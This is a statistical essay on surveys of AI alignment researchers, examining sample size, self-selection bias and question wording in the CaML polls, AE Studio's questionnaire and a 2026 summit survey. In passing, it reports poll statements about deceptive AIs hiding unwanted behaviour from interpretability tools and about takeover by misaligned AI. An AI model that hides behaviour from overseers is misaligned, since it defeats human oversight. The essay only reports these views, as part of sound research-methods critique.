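The three lowest-ranked areas are weak evidence about how the experts view alignment theory. All three are general theory of deep learning, such as why training finds solutions that work on new data, and only three people rated each. Agent foundations ranked somewhat higher, with decision theory 53rd and embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about, 59th. Each had ten or eleven ratings. Feature and circuit analysis, a largely experimental branch of interpretability, came 60th. These rankings suggest that the experts favoured evaluations and monitoring in particular rather than experiments of every kind.

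The tractability question also lowers the ranking of slow work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Access control, which restricts who can reach a model's internal parameters, had the joint third-highest importance score of all 76 areas (4.75). It ranked only 44th because respondents doubted that $10 million and two years would achieve much (a tractability score of 2.75). A theorist who thinks a problem is vital but will take fifteen years to solve should also give it a low tractability score.

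With so few ratings per area, the exact order means little. If one of the three people who rated the top area's importance had answered 3 instead of 5, that area would have dropped to sixth. Different people also rated different areas, so a high score may partly reflect generous raters. And because respondents chose categories they knew, many were probably judging their own field. O'Brien and colleagues couldn't check for this bias because the answers were anonymous.

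### Why the ranking can't answer the question

The questionnaire has no questions about when AGI will arrive or how fast takeoff will be, and no instruction to assume a timeline. Besides answering the rating and background questions, respondents could comment only on how to measure progress, the main challenges and obstacles, and missing areas. The tractability question covers a two-year period, but it is about how soon money would produce results, so respondents could answer it without any view on AGI. O'Brien and colleagues quote AI company leaders who expect human-level AI within a few years, but only in the report's introduction, which respondents didn't see.

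The ratings can't replace the missing questions, because people with opposite expectations about takeoff can have equally good reasons for the same answer. Someone who expects a fast takeoff may want evaluations of dangerous capabilities because there will be little other warning, while someone who expects a slow one may want them because researchers will have time to act on the results. A third person may have no opinion about takeoff but worry that criminals will use today's models for cyberattacks, which can count as severe harm because the definition doesn't require more advanced models.

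O'Brien and colleagues describe eight of the top ten areas as protection against being caught unprepared by "sudden advancements in harmful AI capabilities". This is their interpretation of the ranking, so it doesn't show that the respondents expect sudden advances. The area most closely related to an intelligence explosion was evaluations of automated AI research and development, which test how far a model can advance AI by itself. O'Brien and colleagues left it out, along with 28 other areas, for lack of ratings.

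A correlation needs two answers from each person, and this survey collected only one, so adding research areas or respondents wouldn't help. That answer is also incomplete, because the categories people chose are only a rough guide to their expertise and the questionnaire had no question about their current work. O'Brien and colleagues recommend asking future respondents for their areas of expertise and using the answers in the analysis. Asking about current work, along with takeoff and timelines, would be better still. It is probably too late to ask the original 53 respondents these questions, since only those who chose to leave their names could receive a follow-up.

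## Who answers, and how many answers are needed

A survey that asked alignment researchers about both takeoff and their own work could produce a misleading correlation. If too few people responded, chance could hide a real relationship or create a false one. If the respondents were unrepresentative, adding more of the same kind would make the result look more certain without correcting the bias.

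### What a small sample can detect

StatsDirect's *Sample Size for Pearson's Correlation*, a help page for statistics software, bases its calculation on the Fisher transformation. This converts a correlation r into

z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), also written atanh r.

Correlations can't go above 1 or below −1, so sampling errors near those limits are lopsided. After Fisher's z-transformation, the errors are roughly normal, with a standard deviation (the standard error) of 1/√(n − 3) for n respondents.

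By convention, a result is significant at the 5% level if one at least that far from zero would turn up less than 5% of the time when no correlation exists. This means that z has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Power is the chance that a survey gets a significant result when the correlation is real. For 80% power, the true value has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, or 2.8 in total. Setting atanh r equal to 2.8/√(n − 3) and rearranging gives

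n = (2.8 / atanh r)² + 3.

Detecting a correlation of 0.3 therefore requires about 85 respondents, and detecting a correlation of 0.2 requires about 194. If half the respondents expect a fast takeoff and half work on theory, a correlation of 0.3 means that 65% of those who expect a fast takeoff work on theory, compared with 35% of everyone else. For a correlation of 0.2, the figures are 60% and 40%. The formula is only approximate for yes-or-no answers like these, but close enough for planning.

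The table also shows how much uncertainty would remain if a survey found a correlation of exactly zero.

| Respondents | Smallest correlation detected with 80% power | 95% confidence interval around a result of zero |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.69 | −0.53 to 0.53 |
| 59 | 0.36 | −0.26 to 0.26 |
| 85 | 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.21 |
| 125 | 0.25 | −0.18 to 0.18 |
| 194 | 0.20 | −0.14 to 0.14 |
| 782 | 0.10 | −0.07 to 0.07 |

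About 125 alignment researchers answered AE Studio's questionnaire (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*), enough to detect a moderate relationship between takeoff expectations and agendas but not a weak one. With 59 people, even a measured correlation of exactly zero would be compatible with the 60% and 40% split above, so "no significant correlation" wouldn't mean that the two are unrelated. With 14 people, a survey could reliably detect only an extreme division, such as one where six of the seven people who expect a fast takeoff do theory and only one of the other seven does.

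Significant results from very small samples are also likely to be exaggerated. Among 14 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 to be significant. If the true correlation is 0.2, a survey of that size has only about a 10% chance of finding a significant one, and any it finds will be more than two and a half times too large.

The mix of respondents matters as well as their number. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula for the correlation between a numerical answer and which of two groups the respondent belongs to: the difference between the groups' averages, in standard deviations, multiplied by √(pq), where p and q are the groups' shares of the sample. Suppose theorists and empirical researchers differ by half a standard deviation in how long they expect takeoff to last. The correlation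 is 0.25 if half the respondents are theorists but only 0.15 if a tenth are, and the number of respondents needed rises from about 120 to about 350. A survey designer who expects few theorists may therefore gain more by inviting extra theorists than by inviting more people of every kind.

### How self-selection creates a correlation

An unrepresentative sample can distort the relationships between answers as well as their averages. *Collider scope* (Munafò, Tilling and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two coins and a bell that rings whenever at least one coin lands heads. The coins don't influence each other. But if the bell rings and one coin is tails, the other must be heads, so the results are negatively correlated among tosses that ring the bell. Answering a survey can have the same effect if both takeoff expectations and research agendas affect who answers.

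In an invented example, a field has 400 alignment researchers, with takeoff expectations and agendas completely unrelated.

| Expected takeoff and agenda | Researchers | Response rate | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, theory | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Fast, empirical | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Slow, theory | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| Slow, empirical | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Perhaps people who expect a fast takeoff answer the survey because they consider it urgent, and theorists answer because they are more used to discussing such questions. People with neither reason mostly ignore the invitation. Among respondents, theorists are 60% of those who expect a fast takeoff and 80% of those who expect a slow one. The correlation between expecting a fast takeoff and doing theory is −0.20 among respondents, but zero in the field as a whole.

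With 150 respondents, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to −0.04, so this false correlation would be statistically significant. The overall response rate of 37.5% wouldn't look suspicious, since it is nearly four times that of O'Brien and colleagues' survey of research priorities.

Self-selection can also hide a real correlation. Suppose the four groups have 120, 80, 80 and 120 members, which gives a true correlation of +0.20. With the same response rates, the survey would show a correlation of −0.03, and whoever ran it would probably conclude that takeoff expectations don't matter.

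To tell which way the result is biased, an analyst needs to know the response rate for each combination of agenda and takeoff view, not just that theorists and people who expect a fast takeoff are both more likely to respond. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) explains that the false correlation depends on how the two effects on the response rate combine, and disappears if they multiply exactly. In the example, this would happen if the fourth group responded at a rate of 40% × 40% / 60%, or about 27%. At 40%, the false correlation would be +0.10.

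Small differences in response rates matter much less. Munafò and colleagues simulated a study modelled on UK Biobank, a health study that recruited about 500,000 people, only 5% of those invited. The largest false effect was a change of 0.008 standard deviations in one variable for each standard deviation of the other. It was this small partly because the genetic scores they tested affected participation only indirectly. A survey of 125 people couldn't detect an effect of that size.

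They also found a larger distortion in real data. In a British study of families, a genetic score linked to smoking had no clear relationship with whether mothers had a degree (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no relationship). In a sub-study of only the families with DNA samples from several ages, the odds ratio was 1.20. Mothers with degrees were more likely to be in the sub-study, and smokers were less likely.

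A false correlation of −0.20 therefore needs strong self-selection, such as the sixfold difference in response rates in the example. Surveys of alignment researchers can't easily rule this out, because the takeoff expectations of people who don't answer are unknown.

Their agendas are easier to find from publications, so an analyst might give more weight to groups that responded less. In the example, counting each empirical researcher twice would restore the correct balance between theory and empirical work. But the correlation would still be about −0.22, because most of the missing empirical researchers expect a slow takeoff and the weighting can't correct for that. Griffith and colleagues recommend addressing the problem when choosing the sample. For alignment researchers, this could mean inviting a random selection from a list of the field, following up persistently, and putting a single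 question about takeoff to those who still decline.

### When respondents mostly agree

A real relationship can also look weak because the people in the sample have similar expectations, a problem called range restriction. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) describes it using a scatter plot in which the points form a long, tilted oval. If only the points at one end remain, they look more like a round cloud, and the tilt is harder to see. In the paper's simulation of 1,000 applicants, an entrance test correlated at 0.57 with later success, but at only 0.37 among the 20% whom the university admitted. Most of the drop came from range restriction, and the rest came from admitting applicants on the sum of two scores, which let a high score on one make up for a low score on the other.

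Timelines could produce the same effect in a survey of alignment researchers. Suppose expected AGI dates across the field have a standard deviation of ten years, and expecting a later date has a correlation of 0.4 with doing theory. If a survey is advertised mainly to people who expect AGI soon, the standard deviation among its respondents might be only five years. The correlation would then fall to about 0.21, and detecting it would take about 170 people instead of about 47.

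A formula by the psychologist Robert Thorndike, which Pfaffel and colleagues use, reverses this effect:

ρ = (S/s) r / √(1 + r²(S²/s² − 1)).

Here r and s are the correlation and standard deviation in the sample, and ρ and S are those in the whole population. With r = 0.21 and S/s = 2, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.4. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* points out that a legitimate correction needs accurate estimates of both standard deviations. For alignment researchers, S would have to come from a representative survey of the field, and that survey could measure the correlation directly.

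The formula also assumes a linear relationship, but expecting AGI in two years rather than five probably affects someone's choice of work more than expecting it in thirty years rather than thirty-three.

If nearly everyone in the field expects AGI soon, not just the people sampled, a weak correlation between timelines and agendas is accurate. Timelines then explain little of why researchers' agendas differ. Short timelines could still be why most of the field does empirical work, but a survey can't show this if all its respondents expect AGI soon.

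### The 2026 polls by Compassion Aligned Machine Learning

Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) is an organisation that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. It ran polls on controversial questions in alignment in June and July 2026. For the July round, CaML asked a panel of 14 researchers to respond privately to 14 statements on an 11-point scale, from −5 (strongly disagree) to +5 (strongly agree). It then put these statements and one more to the wider community on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, and received 1,444 votes across the 15 polls.

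A survey of 1,444 people could reliably detect a correlation as small as about 0.07. But one person could vote in every poll, and each poll received an average of 96 votes. Two typical polls would therefore share at most about 96 voters, enough to reliably detect a correlation of about 0.28 or larger. The voters also didn't have to be alignment researchers.

The panel and the community differed most on whether extra work on s-risks (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale) is more important than extra work on x-risks (existential risks such as human extinction). The community leaned towards disagreeing (an average of −1.2) and the panel towards agreeing (+1.2). They also differed on whether deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. In the community, 84% agreed, but the panel was close to evenly split, with an average of +0.4. Both groups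 disagreed that s-risk research was on track, and only 3 of the 73 community voters on that statement agreed.

The panel's averages are imprecise. Its answers on s-risks had a standard deviation of 3.2, so even if the panel were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for its average would run from about −0.6 to +3.0. The gap between panel and community is probably too large to be due to chance alone, although it is the largest of the fourteen gaps.

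But the panel wasn't a random sample, and a commenter named Howie Lempel objected to its makeup. He counted about five members who seemed to work primarily on animal welfare or digital sentience, another who focused on astronomical suffering, and at least one more who was unusually concerned with suffering. He doubted that anyone would say close to half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML had acknowledged that its panel was probably more interested in these subjects than the broader alignment community was, but Lempel thought the caveat was "pretty understated" and too important to leave until the end.

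CaML agreed that the criticism was fair, but argued that it helped to have panelists who had thought deeply about the subject. The EA Forum report now describes most of the panel as focused on s-risks, but the version CaML posted on LessWrong, another discussion site, does not.

Expertise in s-risks is a good reason to consult these people about s-risks, but it doesn't make their average representative of alignment researchers. The seven members Lempel had in mind could account for the whole gap between the panel and the community. If they averaged +4 on the s-risk statement and the other seven averaged −1.6, the panel would average +1.2, as it did, and the other seven would be close to the community's −1.2. The +4 and −1.6 are invented to illustrate how strongly the choice of a few panel members can affect the result.

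The community polls also had a selection problem, because people could vote only on the EA Forum. CaML tried to reach a wider audience by advertising the polls on LessWrong and the blog Astral Codex Ten, and suggested using a separate form in future.

Many participants complained about the wording. Commenting on *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026), Vasco Grilo wrote that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. For instance, he could interpret "post-AGI" as a state the world had already reached or one it never would. He recommended making the statements precise enough for Metaculus, a forecasting site, and said he would give the results very little weight. Woodward replied that there might be a trade-off between clarity and accessibility. Another commenter, Vakus Drake, had thought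 a statement about "AI values alignment" was comparing aligned AI with unaligned AI. Tidmarsh explained that the phrase meant training AI to hold specific values, as opposed to properties such as openness to correction.

Random misunderstandings weaken a correlation, much as pooling answers to different wordings does. If misunderstandings cause half the variation in answers to a takeoff question, a true correlation of 0.3 appears as about 0.21, and a survey needs about twice as many people to detect it.

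Theorists and empirical researchers can also misunderstand a question in different ways. Dawn Drescher, who later sat on the July panel, commented on the June round, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026). She wrote that people interested in decision theory and agent foundations usually mean something very sophisticated by "AI alignment", while others mean an AI that behaves roughly like a well-intentioned person. A theorist and an empirical researcher could therefore give different answers about alignment even if they agree about the world.

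Respondents could also give the same answer for opposite reasons. One June statement was that robust alignment requires intervention during pretraining, the first stage of training a model. Brazilek explained that people should disagree if they thought later training was sufficient or if they thought alignment needed a new paradigm. The first view fits an empirical agenda and the second could motivate theoretical work, but the poll recorded both as disagreement.

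CaML added clarifications after the July panel had answered, and Brazilek promised another while the community was voting. Some of the difference between the panel's answers and the community's may therefore come from the wording.

None of the 15 statements in CaML's *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* is about takeoff speed or the date of AGI. One mentions a post-AGI world but not when it will arrive. Another is about whether research into how language models learn is underrated compared with work on instilling specific behaviours, so the votes show what people think of that research rather than what their own agendas are.

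The published report doesn't relate beliefs about takeoff to research agendas. It mainly gives averages and standard deviations for each statement, so readers can't see how one person's answers relate to each other. Drake suggested adding a question about moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) and a way to filter the other results by people's answers to it. The same kind of filter would be useful here if the polls also asked about takeoff and people's current work.

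## The 2024 questionnaire of alignment researchers

AE Studio's questionnaire comes closer to a useful test than CaML's polls do, because the same people rated approaches to alignment and answered questions about when to expect AGI. The company released the anonymised answers, so an analyst can compare each person's timeline with their ratings. It isn't a direct test, because AE Studio's write-up mentions no question about takeoff speed or about which approach respondents work on.

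### Who answered

AE Studio is a for-profit company that does some alignment research. On 3 February 2024, it invited LessWrong readers to take part in its survey in a post titled *Survey for alignment researchers!* (Berg, 2024). It promised to donate $40 per eligible respondent to an AI safety organisation of the respondent's choice. On 9 March, it updated the post to say that it was pausing donations for later responses because the sample was now a reasonable size. Most of the answers therefore probably date from February and early March, although according to the write-up, published on 3 May, the survey began "last month".

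About 125 people completed the form, nearly all of them recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. According to AE Studio, 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, and about 80% had funding for their work. About 75% had been doing this work for more than a year, and about 40% for two years or more. Most were under 30. Their employers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, METR and Redwood Research, along with training programmes such as MATS and AI Safety Camp. An organisation was listed if it had even one respondent, so the list doesn't show how many people came from the large laboratories.

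A reader of the invitation asked who counted as an alignment researcher, and whether that included someone who had taken an introductory course or someone who had never posted on LessWrong. AE Studio replied that the form had places to record such things, and encouraged "anyone who is associated with alignment" to answer. But only researchers with current grant funding were eligible for the donations. Berg and colleagues report donations of $3,720, or $40 for each of 93 people.

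Another reader, who started the form and gave up, found it long, disliked the required questions and thought that a little-known company would put many researchers off. The reader guessed that the people who finished were probably more junior and valued their time less. AE Studio answered with the list of employers and the figures on funding and experience. It added that $40 for about fifteen minutes' work comes to roughly $160 an hour.

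The figures on funding and experience are good evidence that most respondents were more than casual readers. But they cover only the people who finished the survey, so they can't show how those people differed from the ones who gave up. A donation also appeals most to people who care about the recipient. One respondent commented on AE Studio's EA Forum post that they had heard about the survey in AI Safety Camp's chat group when the camp's funding was in doubt. They filled it in largely for the $40 donation, though they were unsure whether they counted as an alignment researcher. The camp received 37 of the 93 donations. AE Studio replied that only 7 of the 124 participants had reported being involved with the camp, and that the camp's public appeal for money may have made it a popular choice.

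The same commenter found that some results depended on who counted as a researcher. Among respondents who had published a paper, about 55% supported pausing AI development, compared with about 75% of those who hadn't. AE Studio says that its key results generally hold up when it filters the sample in ways like this. Those results are mostly about what the majority thinks, though, and a correlation can be more sensitive to who is in the sample. Suppose newcomers expect AGI sooner than established researchers do and also think less of theory. The whole sample would then show a correlation between short timelines and low ratings for theory, even if there were none within either group. Anyone using the data to study timelines should therefore also calculate the correlation within each group.

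### How they rated the approaches

Respondents rated how promising they found several groups of approaches, on a five-point scale from "very unpromising" to "very promising". The groups came from the 2023 Shallow review. AE Studio reports this order, from most to least promising:

1. Evaluations and interpretability.
2. Ways of controlling a model's behaviour.
3. Using AI to solve alignment.
4. Theory work.

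Respondents also predicted how the community would rate each group, and their predictions were accurate.

This order has some independent support. A commenter from MATS told AE Studio that applicants and interested mentors for the MATS summer 2024 programme had similarly put evaluations and interpretability first and theory last. These people were choosing research to do or supervise, so their preferences are closer to research agendas than the survey's ratings are. However, some of them may also have answered the survey, since MATS was among the respondents' employers. The commenter also pointed out that some cooperative AI research, which MATS classes as theory, is mainly empirical.

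The word "promising" causes a further problem because it can suggest something new and undeveloped. A commenter from Rethink Priorities, which runs a large regular survey of effective altruists, made this point about a parallel survey in which AE Studio asked roughly 250 effective altruists to rate causes. AE Studio had already pointed out in the same discussion that respondents could validly have given every cause the top rating.

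The same is true of the alignment ratings. One respondent might rate the four approaches 5, 5, 5 and 4, with theory listed last, and another might rate them 2, 2, 2 and 3. The first respondent gives theory a higher raw score, but theory is the first respondent's least favourite approach and the second's favourite. Subtracting each person's average rating corrects for this, giving theory scores of −0.75 and +0.75. These adjusted scores are probably a better guide to what each person would choose to work on.

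AE Studio is open about its stake in how people read these results. It is interested in neglected approaches to alignment and expects nearly all of them to fall into the unpopular theory group. The ranking goes against that interest, so the company is unlikely to have slanted the questions to produce it.

AE Studio suspects that researchers prefer evaluations and interpretability because progress there is tangible, measurable and prestigious in the short term. It thinks these approaches may be "something of a local optimum", meaning that they may beat the obvious alternatives without being the best strategy overall. This is a guess about researchers' motives, because the questionnaire didn't ask respondents to explain their ratings. Most respondents doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, or that it covered the plausible approaches well. Those answers support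 trying new approaches but don't show which ones to try.

In an open letter on alignment, AE Studio calls the people it surveyed "top alignment researchers". Some of them may well be, but the invitation was open to anyone associated with the field.

### AGI within five years

Respondents were asked how far they agreed that there would be AGI within the next five years, or by early 2029. Most didn't expect it, but they thought that alignment researchers as a whole did. AE Studio found a similar pattern for the statement "I expect there will be superintelligent AI in the next five years."

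AE Studio says that most researchers "do not actively expect" AGI in that period, which could include people who chose the middle of the scale. The write-up also does not define AGI.

AE Studio takes the difference between respondents' own answers and their predictions to mean that they misjudged the community. But their predictions may have been right and their own views untypical. Something similar may have happened in the parallel survey of effective altruists, where respondents rated global health and animal welfare as the most promising causes but predicted that the community would favour AI risk and other existential risks. According to the commenter from Rethink Priorities, its much larger surveys found that people working at effective altruist organisations gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. AE Studio objected that the two surveys had asked different questions of different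 people, but acknowledged that its respondents' predictions were closer to Rethink Priorities' earlier findings than their own views were. Because AE Studio recruited alignment researchers in much the same way, their answers about AGI could be untypical too.

Beliefs about colleagues' timelines could also affect what people work on. A researcher who thinks everyone else expects AGI by 2029 may assume that many of them are already working on quick, practical methods, and so may see theory as neglected even if their own timeline is short. The questionnaire recorded both beliefs, so an analyst could check whether approach ratings follow people's own timelines or the timelines they attribute to others.

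AE Studio assumes that timelines "will naturally calibrate the speed and intensity of research being undertaken", and suggests funding some faster agendas in case AGI arrives earlier than most researchers expect. The group averages don't clearly support this assumption. Most respondents thought AGI was more than five years away, but still preferred the approaches in which AE Studio thinks short-term progress is easiest. They may have expected AGI in seven years, which would leave little time for theory, or their preference may have had nothing to do with timelines. It might be possible to tell which from individual answers, but not from the averages.

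### The correlation between timelines and ratings

If short timelines make quick results more valuable, people who agree with the AGI statement should rate evaluations and interpretability higher and theory lower. AE Studio's write-up doesn't report a correlation between agreement with the AGI statement and any of the approach ratings.

The company did make it possible to calculate one. Its public code repository, *alignment-survey-dashboard*, contains the anonymised data from both surveys and the code for an online tool that lets people filter the respondents, compare groups and run simple predictive models. AE Studio called its write-up a first pass and promised to add interesting results that readers sent in.

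Even with all 124 respondents, the estimate would be fairly imprecise. A measured correlation of −0.30 between expecting AGI soon and rating theory highly would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.45 to −0.13. That would be good evidence of a real relationship, but the relationship could be anywhere from weak to quite strong. A measured correlation of −0.10 would have an interval from −0.27 to +0.08, which includes zero.

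Temperament could account for part of any correlation. The questionnaire included standard scales for personality and moral values, and AE Studio trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict people's views on alignment from their scores. The model did significantly better than chance. For ratings of ways to control AI, the most useful single score was the respondent's own self-control, though with so few people and so many scores, it could easily have ranked first by chance. If temperament affects approach ratings, it might also affect AGI forecasts. An anxious person, for example, might expect AGI sooner and also prefer work that produces safeguards quickly, without either view causing the other. The data include a neuroticism score, so an analyst could test this explanation.

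Even a clear result would show only what respondents thought in early 2024. Asking the same questions again would measure something slightly different, because "the next five years" now runs to late 2031.

### A crude measure of takeoff

Combined answers to the questionnaire's two timeline statements reveal less about takeoff expectations than they might seem to. Someone who expects AGI within five years but not superintelligence appears to expect a gap between them, while someone who expects both appears to expect a short gap or none.

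| AGI within five years | Superintelligence within five years | Expected takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | Agree | Probably under five years |
| Agree | Disagree | Anything from weeks to decades, or none at all |
| Disagree | Disagree | Unknown |
| Disagree | Agree | Unclear, because the answers conflict under the usual definitions |

A researcher can disagree with the superintelligence statement and still expect a fast takeoff. Suppose one researcher expects AGI in 2040 and superintelligence two months later, while another expects AGI in 2027 and superintelligence in 2060. Both should disagree that superintelligence will arrive by early 2029, although the first expects a two-month takeoff and the second expects one lasting thirty-three years.

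Looking at both answers distinguishes these two people, but it doesn't work for every pair of researchers. A third researcher might expect AGI in December 2028 and superintelligence six months later, in June 2029. Because the five-year limit falls between those dates, this person would agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, just like the researcher who expects a takeoff of thirty-three years.

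The measure works worst for people who disagree with both statements, who are probably the largest group. One of them might give AGI a 10% chance of arriving by early 2029 and superintelligence a 9% chance, which implies a 90% chance that superintelligence arrives by then if AGI does. Another might give chances of 10% and 1%, which implies only a 10% chance. Both would probably choose "strongly disagree" for both statements.

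Asking for probabilities would help. Dividing the probability of superintelligence within five years by the probability of AGI within five years gives 90% for one of these people and 10% for the other, which reflects their different views of takeoff. However, the ratio also depends on timelines. Suppose two people are certain that takeoff will last exactly two years. One thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years, which implies a 50% chance of AGI within five years and a 30% chance of superintelligence, a ratio of 60%. The other thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next four years, which implies chances of 100% and 75%, a ratio of 75%. An analyst would conclude that the second person expects a faster takeoff, although the two differ only in their timelines. If short timelines lead people to prefer empirical work, this measure could show a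 correlation between "takeoff" and approach ratings that is due to timelines.

The group that appears to expect a gap between AGI and superintelligence may be small, which would leave few useful answers. AE Studio describes the distributions of responses to the two statements as similar. On the usual definitions, anyone who expects superintelligence within five years should also expect AGI by then, so if nearly equal numbers agreed with each statement, few people can have agreed only with the one about AGI.

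Suppose 30 respondents expected AGI within five years and half of them also expected superintelligence. Comparing how the two groups of 15 rated theory would reliably detect a correlation only if it were about 0.49 or higher, which is much larger than anyone has good reason to expect from such a rough measure.

### Patience and support for theory

The nearest result that AE Studio did publish is about patience. The questionnaire included part of the Monetary Choice Questionnaire, in which people choose between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later. Their choices give an estimate of k, the rate at which they discount the future. In the usual model, a sum A that arrives after a delay of D days is worth

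V = A/(1 + kD)

today. Someone who is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in 50 days has a k of 0.02, and a more patient person has a lower k.

AE Studio reports that k correlates with support for theory work (r = 0.19, p = 0.03), so less patient respondents tended to rate theory more highly. AE Studio suggests that people who discount the future more may feel less urgency about alignment, and so be more willing to support work without an immediate practical use. If so, this would be indirect evidence that researchers' sense of how much time is left influences which approaches they favour.

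The write-up doesn't give a sample size or confidence interval for this result. The p-value is consistent with a sample of only the 124 alignment researchers, and would be far smaller if the calculation had included the 250 effective altruists. With 124 people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is about 0.01 to 0.35. AE Studio calls the correlation moderate, but differences in k would account for only about 4% of the variation in ratings of theory.

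A few very impatient respondents who like theory might be enough to produce the correlation of 0.19. Berg and colleagues report that more than 70% of the alignment researchers had extremely low discount rates, which leaves fewer than 40 people to supply most of the variation in k.

The more serious difficulty is that AE Studio could have tested many other relationships in the same data. A p-value of 0.03 means that there would be a 3% chance of a correlation at least this large if the two variables were unrelated. That is fairly persuasive when someone tests a single prediction, but less so when someone looks through many correlations and reports an interesting one, because each additional test is another chance for a false positive (a significant result where no relationship exists).

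If 20 independent tests use the 5% threshold and none of the relationships is real, the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64%.

AE Studio measured at least twelve traits: five for personality, three for moral values, and one each for risk-taking, discounting, self-control and communal orientation. Testing each trait against the ratings of all four approaches would take 48 tests, and on average 2.4 of these would be significant even if no trait were related to any rating. The traits are related to one another, so the tests wouldn't be independent. The 64% formula assumes independence, but the average of 2.4 doesn't depend on it.

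Some of the 48 relationships may be real. If five are, each with a true correlation of 0.19, a survey of 124 people would have about a 56% chance of detecting each one. On average, it would find 2.8 of them, along with about 2.2 false positives from the other 43 tests. More than two in five of the significant results would then be false, and readers couldn't tell which ones from a p-value of 0.03.

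In its write-up, AE Studio doesn't say how many correlations it examined or mention any correction for multiple testing. But it calls the project exploratory, describes the aim as casting "a wide psychometric net", and recommends narrower studies to replicate the main results. That is a fair way to present such data, and the correlation with patience appears only in an appendix of miscellaneous findings.

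The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. Even if AE Studio had compared k with only the four approach ratings, the threshold would be 0.0125, and a p-value of 0.03 wouldn't meet it.

Even if the result were replicated, its meaning would be unclear. Choices about money over weeks or months measure personal impatience, which may have little to do with when someone expects AGI or how fast they expect takeoff to be. AE Studio's explanation is also easy to reverse, since impatient people might prefer research that produces results soon, and a negative correlation with support for theory would then have seemed just as natural. Someone who expects AGI to transform the economy within a few years might have a good reason to take the money now, so a high k could indicate a short timeline. Theorists might also have less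 secure funding, which would make $50 today harder to turn down.

The correlation between the AGI statement and ratings of theory would be easier to interpret, because there is already a reason to expect it to be negative. An analyst who states that prediction in advance and tests nothing else doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, and with 124 respondents a correlation of about −0.18 would be significant. Testing both timeline statements against all four approach ratings would take eight tests, and with a Bonferroni correction a correlation would have to reach about 0.24 in either direction to be significant.

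## Surveys of AI safety leaders and strategists

Leaders of AI safety organisations help decide which research gets money and staff. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting about risks to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees before the event. They published results for the 59 who agreed to share their answers. Unlike AE Studio, they reported how respondents' priorities varied with their timelines.

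The organisers defined AGI as an AI system or collection of systems that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A job counts as automatable when machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply than people, even if no employer uses them. The median respondent gave AGI a 50% chance of existing by 2033. The middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045.

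AI Impacts defines an automatable occupation in nearly the same way, but its combined forecast in the 2024 round was 2098. Part of the difference may come from asking about 90% of roles instead of every occupation, since the last few jobs could take much longer to automate. The two surveys also questioned very different people.

In an optional question, 48 respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 25% chance of existing, and their median answer was 2030. Both medians are dates for the arrival of AGI, so the three years between them don't measure the length of takeoff. None of the reported questions was about what happens after AGI.

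### A split at 2032

The organisers asked whether the community working on existential risk should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to various risks and fields. Answers ran from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it. "Better futures" work, which tries to improve the long-term future beyond avoiding catastrophe, averaged +0.51. Takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14, a slight preference for fewer resources.

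Respondents disagreed about misaligned AI according to their timelines. Those whose 50% year was 2032 or earlier leaned towards more resources, while those who gave a later year leaned substantially towards fewer. According to the organisers, the second group accounts for almost all of the negative average. (They also say that an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the write-up, and that they checked every claim by hand and found no errors.)

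The other published figures limit how large or small these groups can be. The median year was 2033, so at most 29 people answered 2032 or earlier. The lower quartile was 2031, so at least 15 people did.

They also suggest how large the split might be. If all 59 people rated misaligned AI, an average of −0.14 means that their scores added up to −8. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 24 people were in the earlier group and averaged +0.25, for a total of +6. The 35 people in the later group would then total −14 and average −0.40. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, this difference would correspond to a correlation of about 0.32 between an earlier date and wanting more resources, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.53. That would be reasonable evidence that the groups differ, but it would leave the size of the difference very uncertain.

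Some people may also be in the wrong group for studying alignment. Several respondents said including physical jobs in the definition had made their dates later, and one estimated the effect at one to three years. Half of the sample answered between 2031 and 2036, so a shift of that size would move many people across the 2032 cutoff. Someone who expects AI to do all computer work in 2031 but robots to do all physical work only in 2034 would be in the longer-timeline group, though the earlier date probably matters more for alignment research.

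### A category of risk covers many agendas

People who want more resources devoted to the threat of misaligned AI may favour different research agendas. An agent foundations theorist, an interpretability researcher and a campaigner for a pause in AI development could all want to prevent the same takeover. One respondent wanted a separate category for slowing or pausing AI and would have given it "much more".

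Respondents who wanted fewer resources for an issue weren't necessarily unconcerned about it, because the question was about changes from current spending. One respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support and that their answers mainly reflected which ones seemed most neglected.

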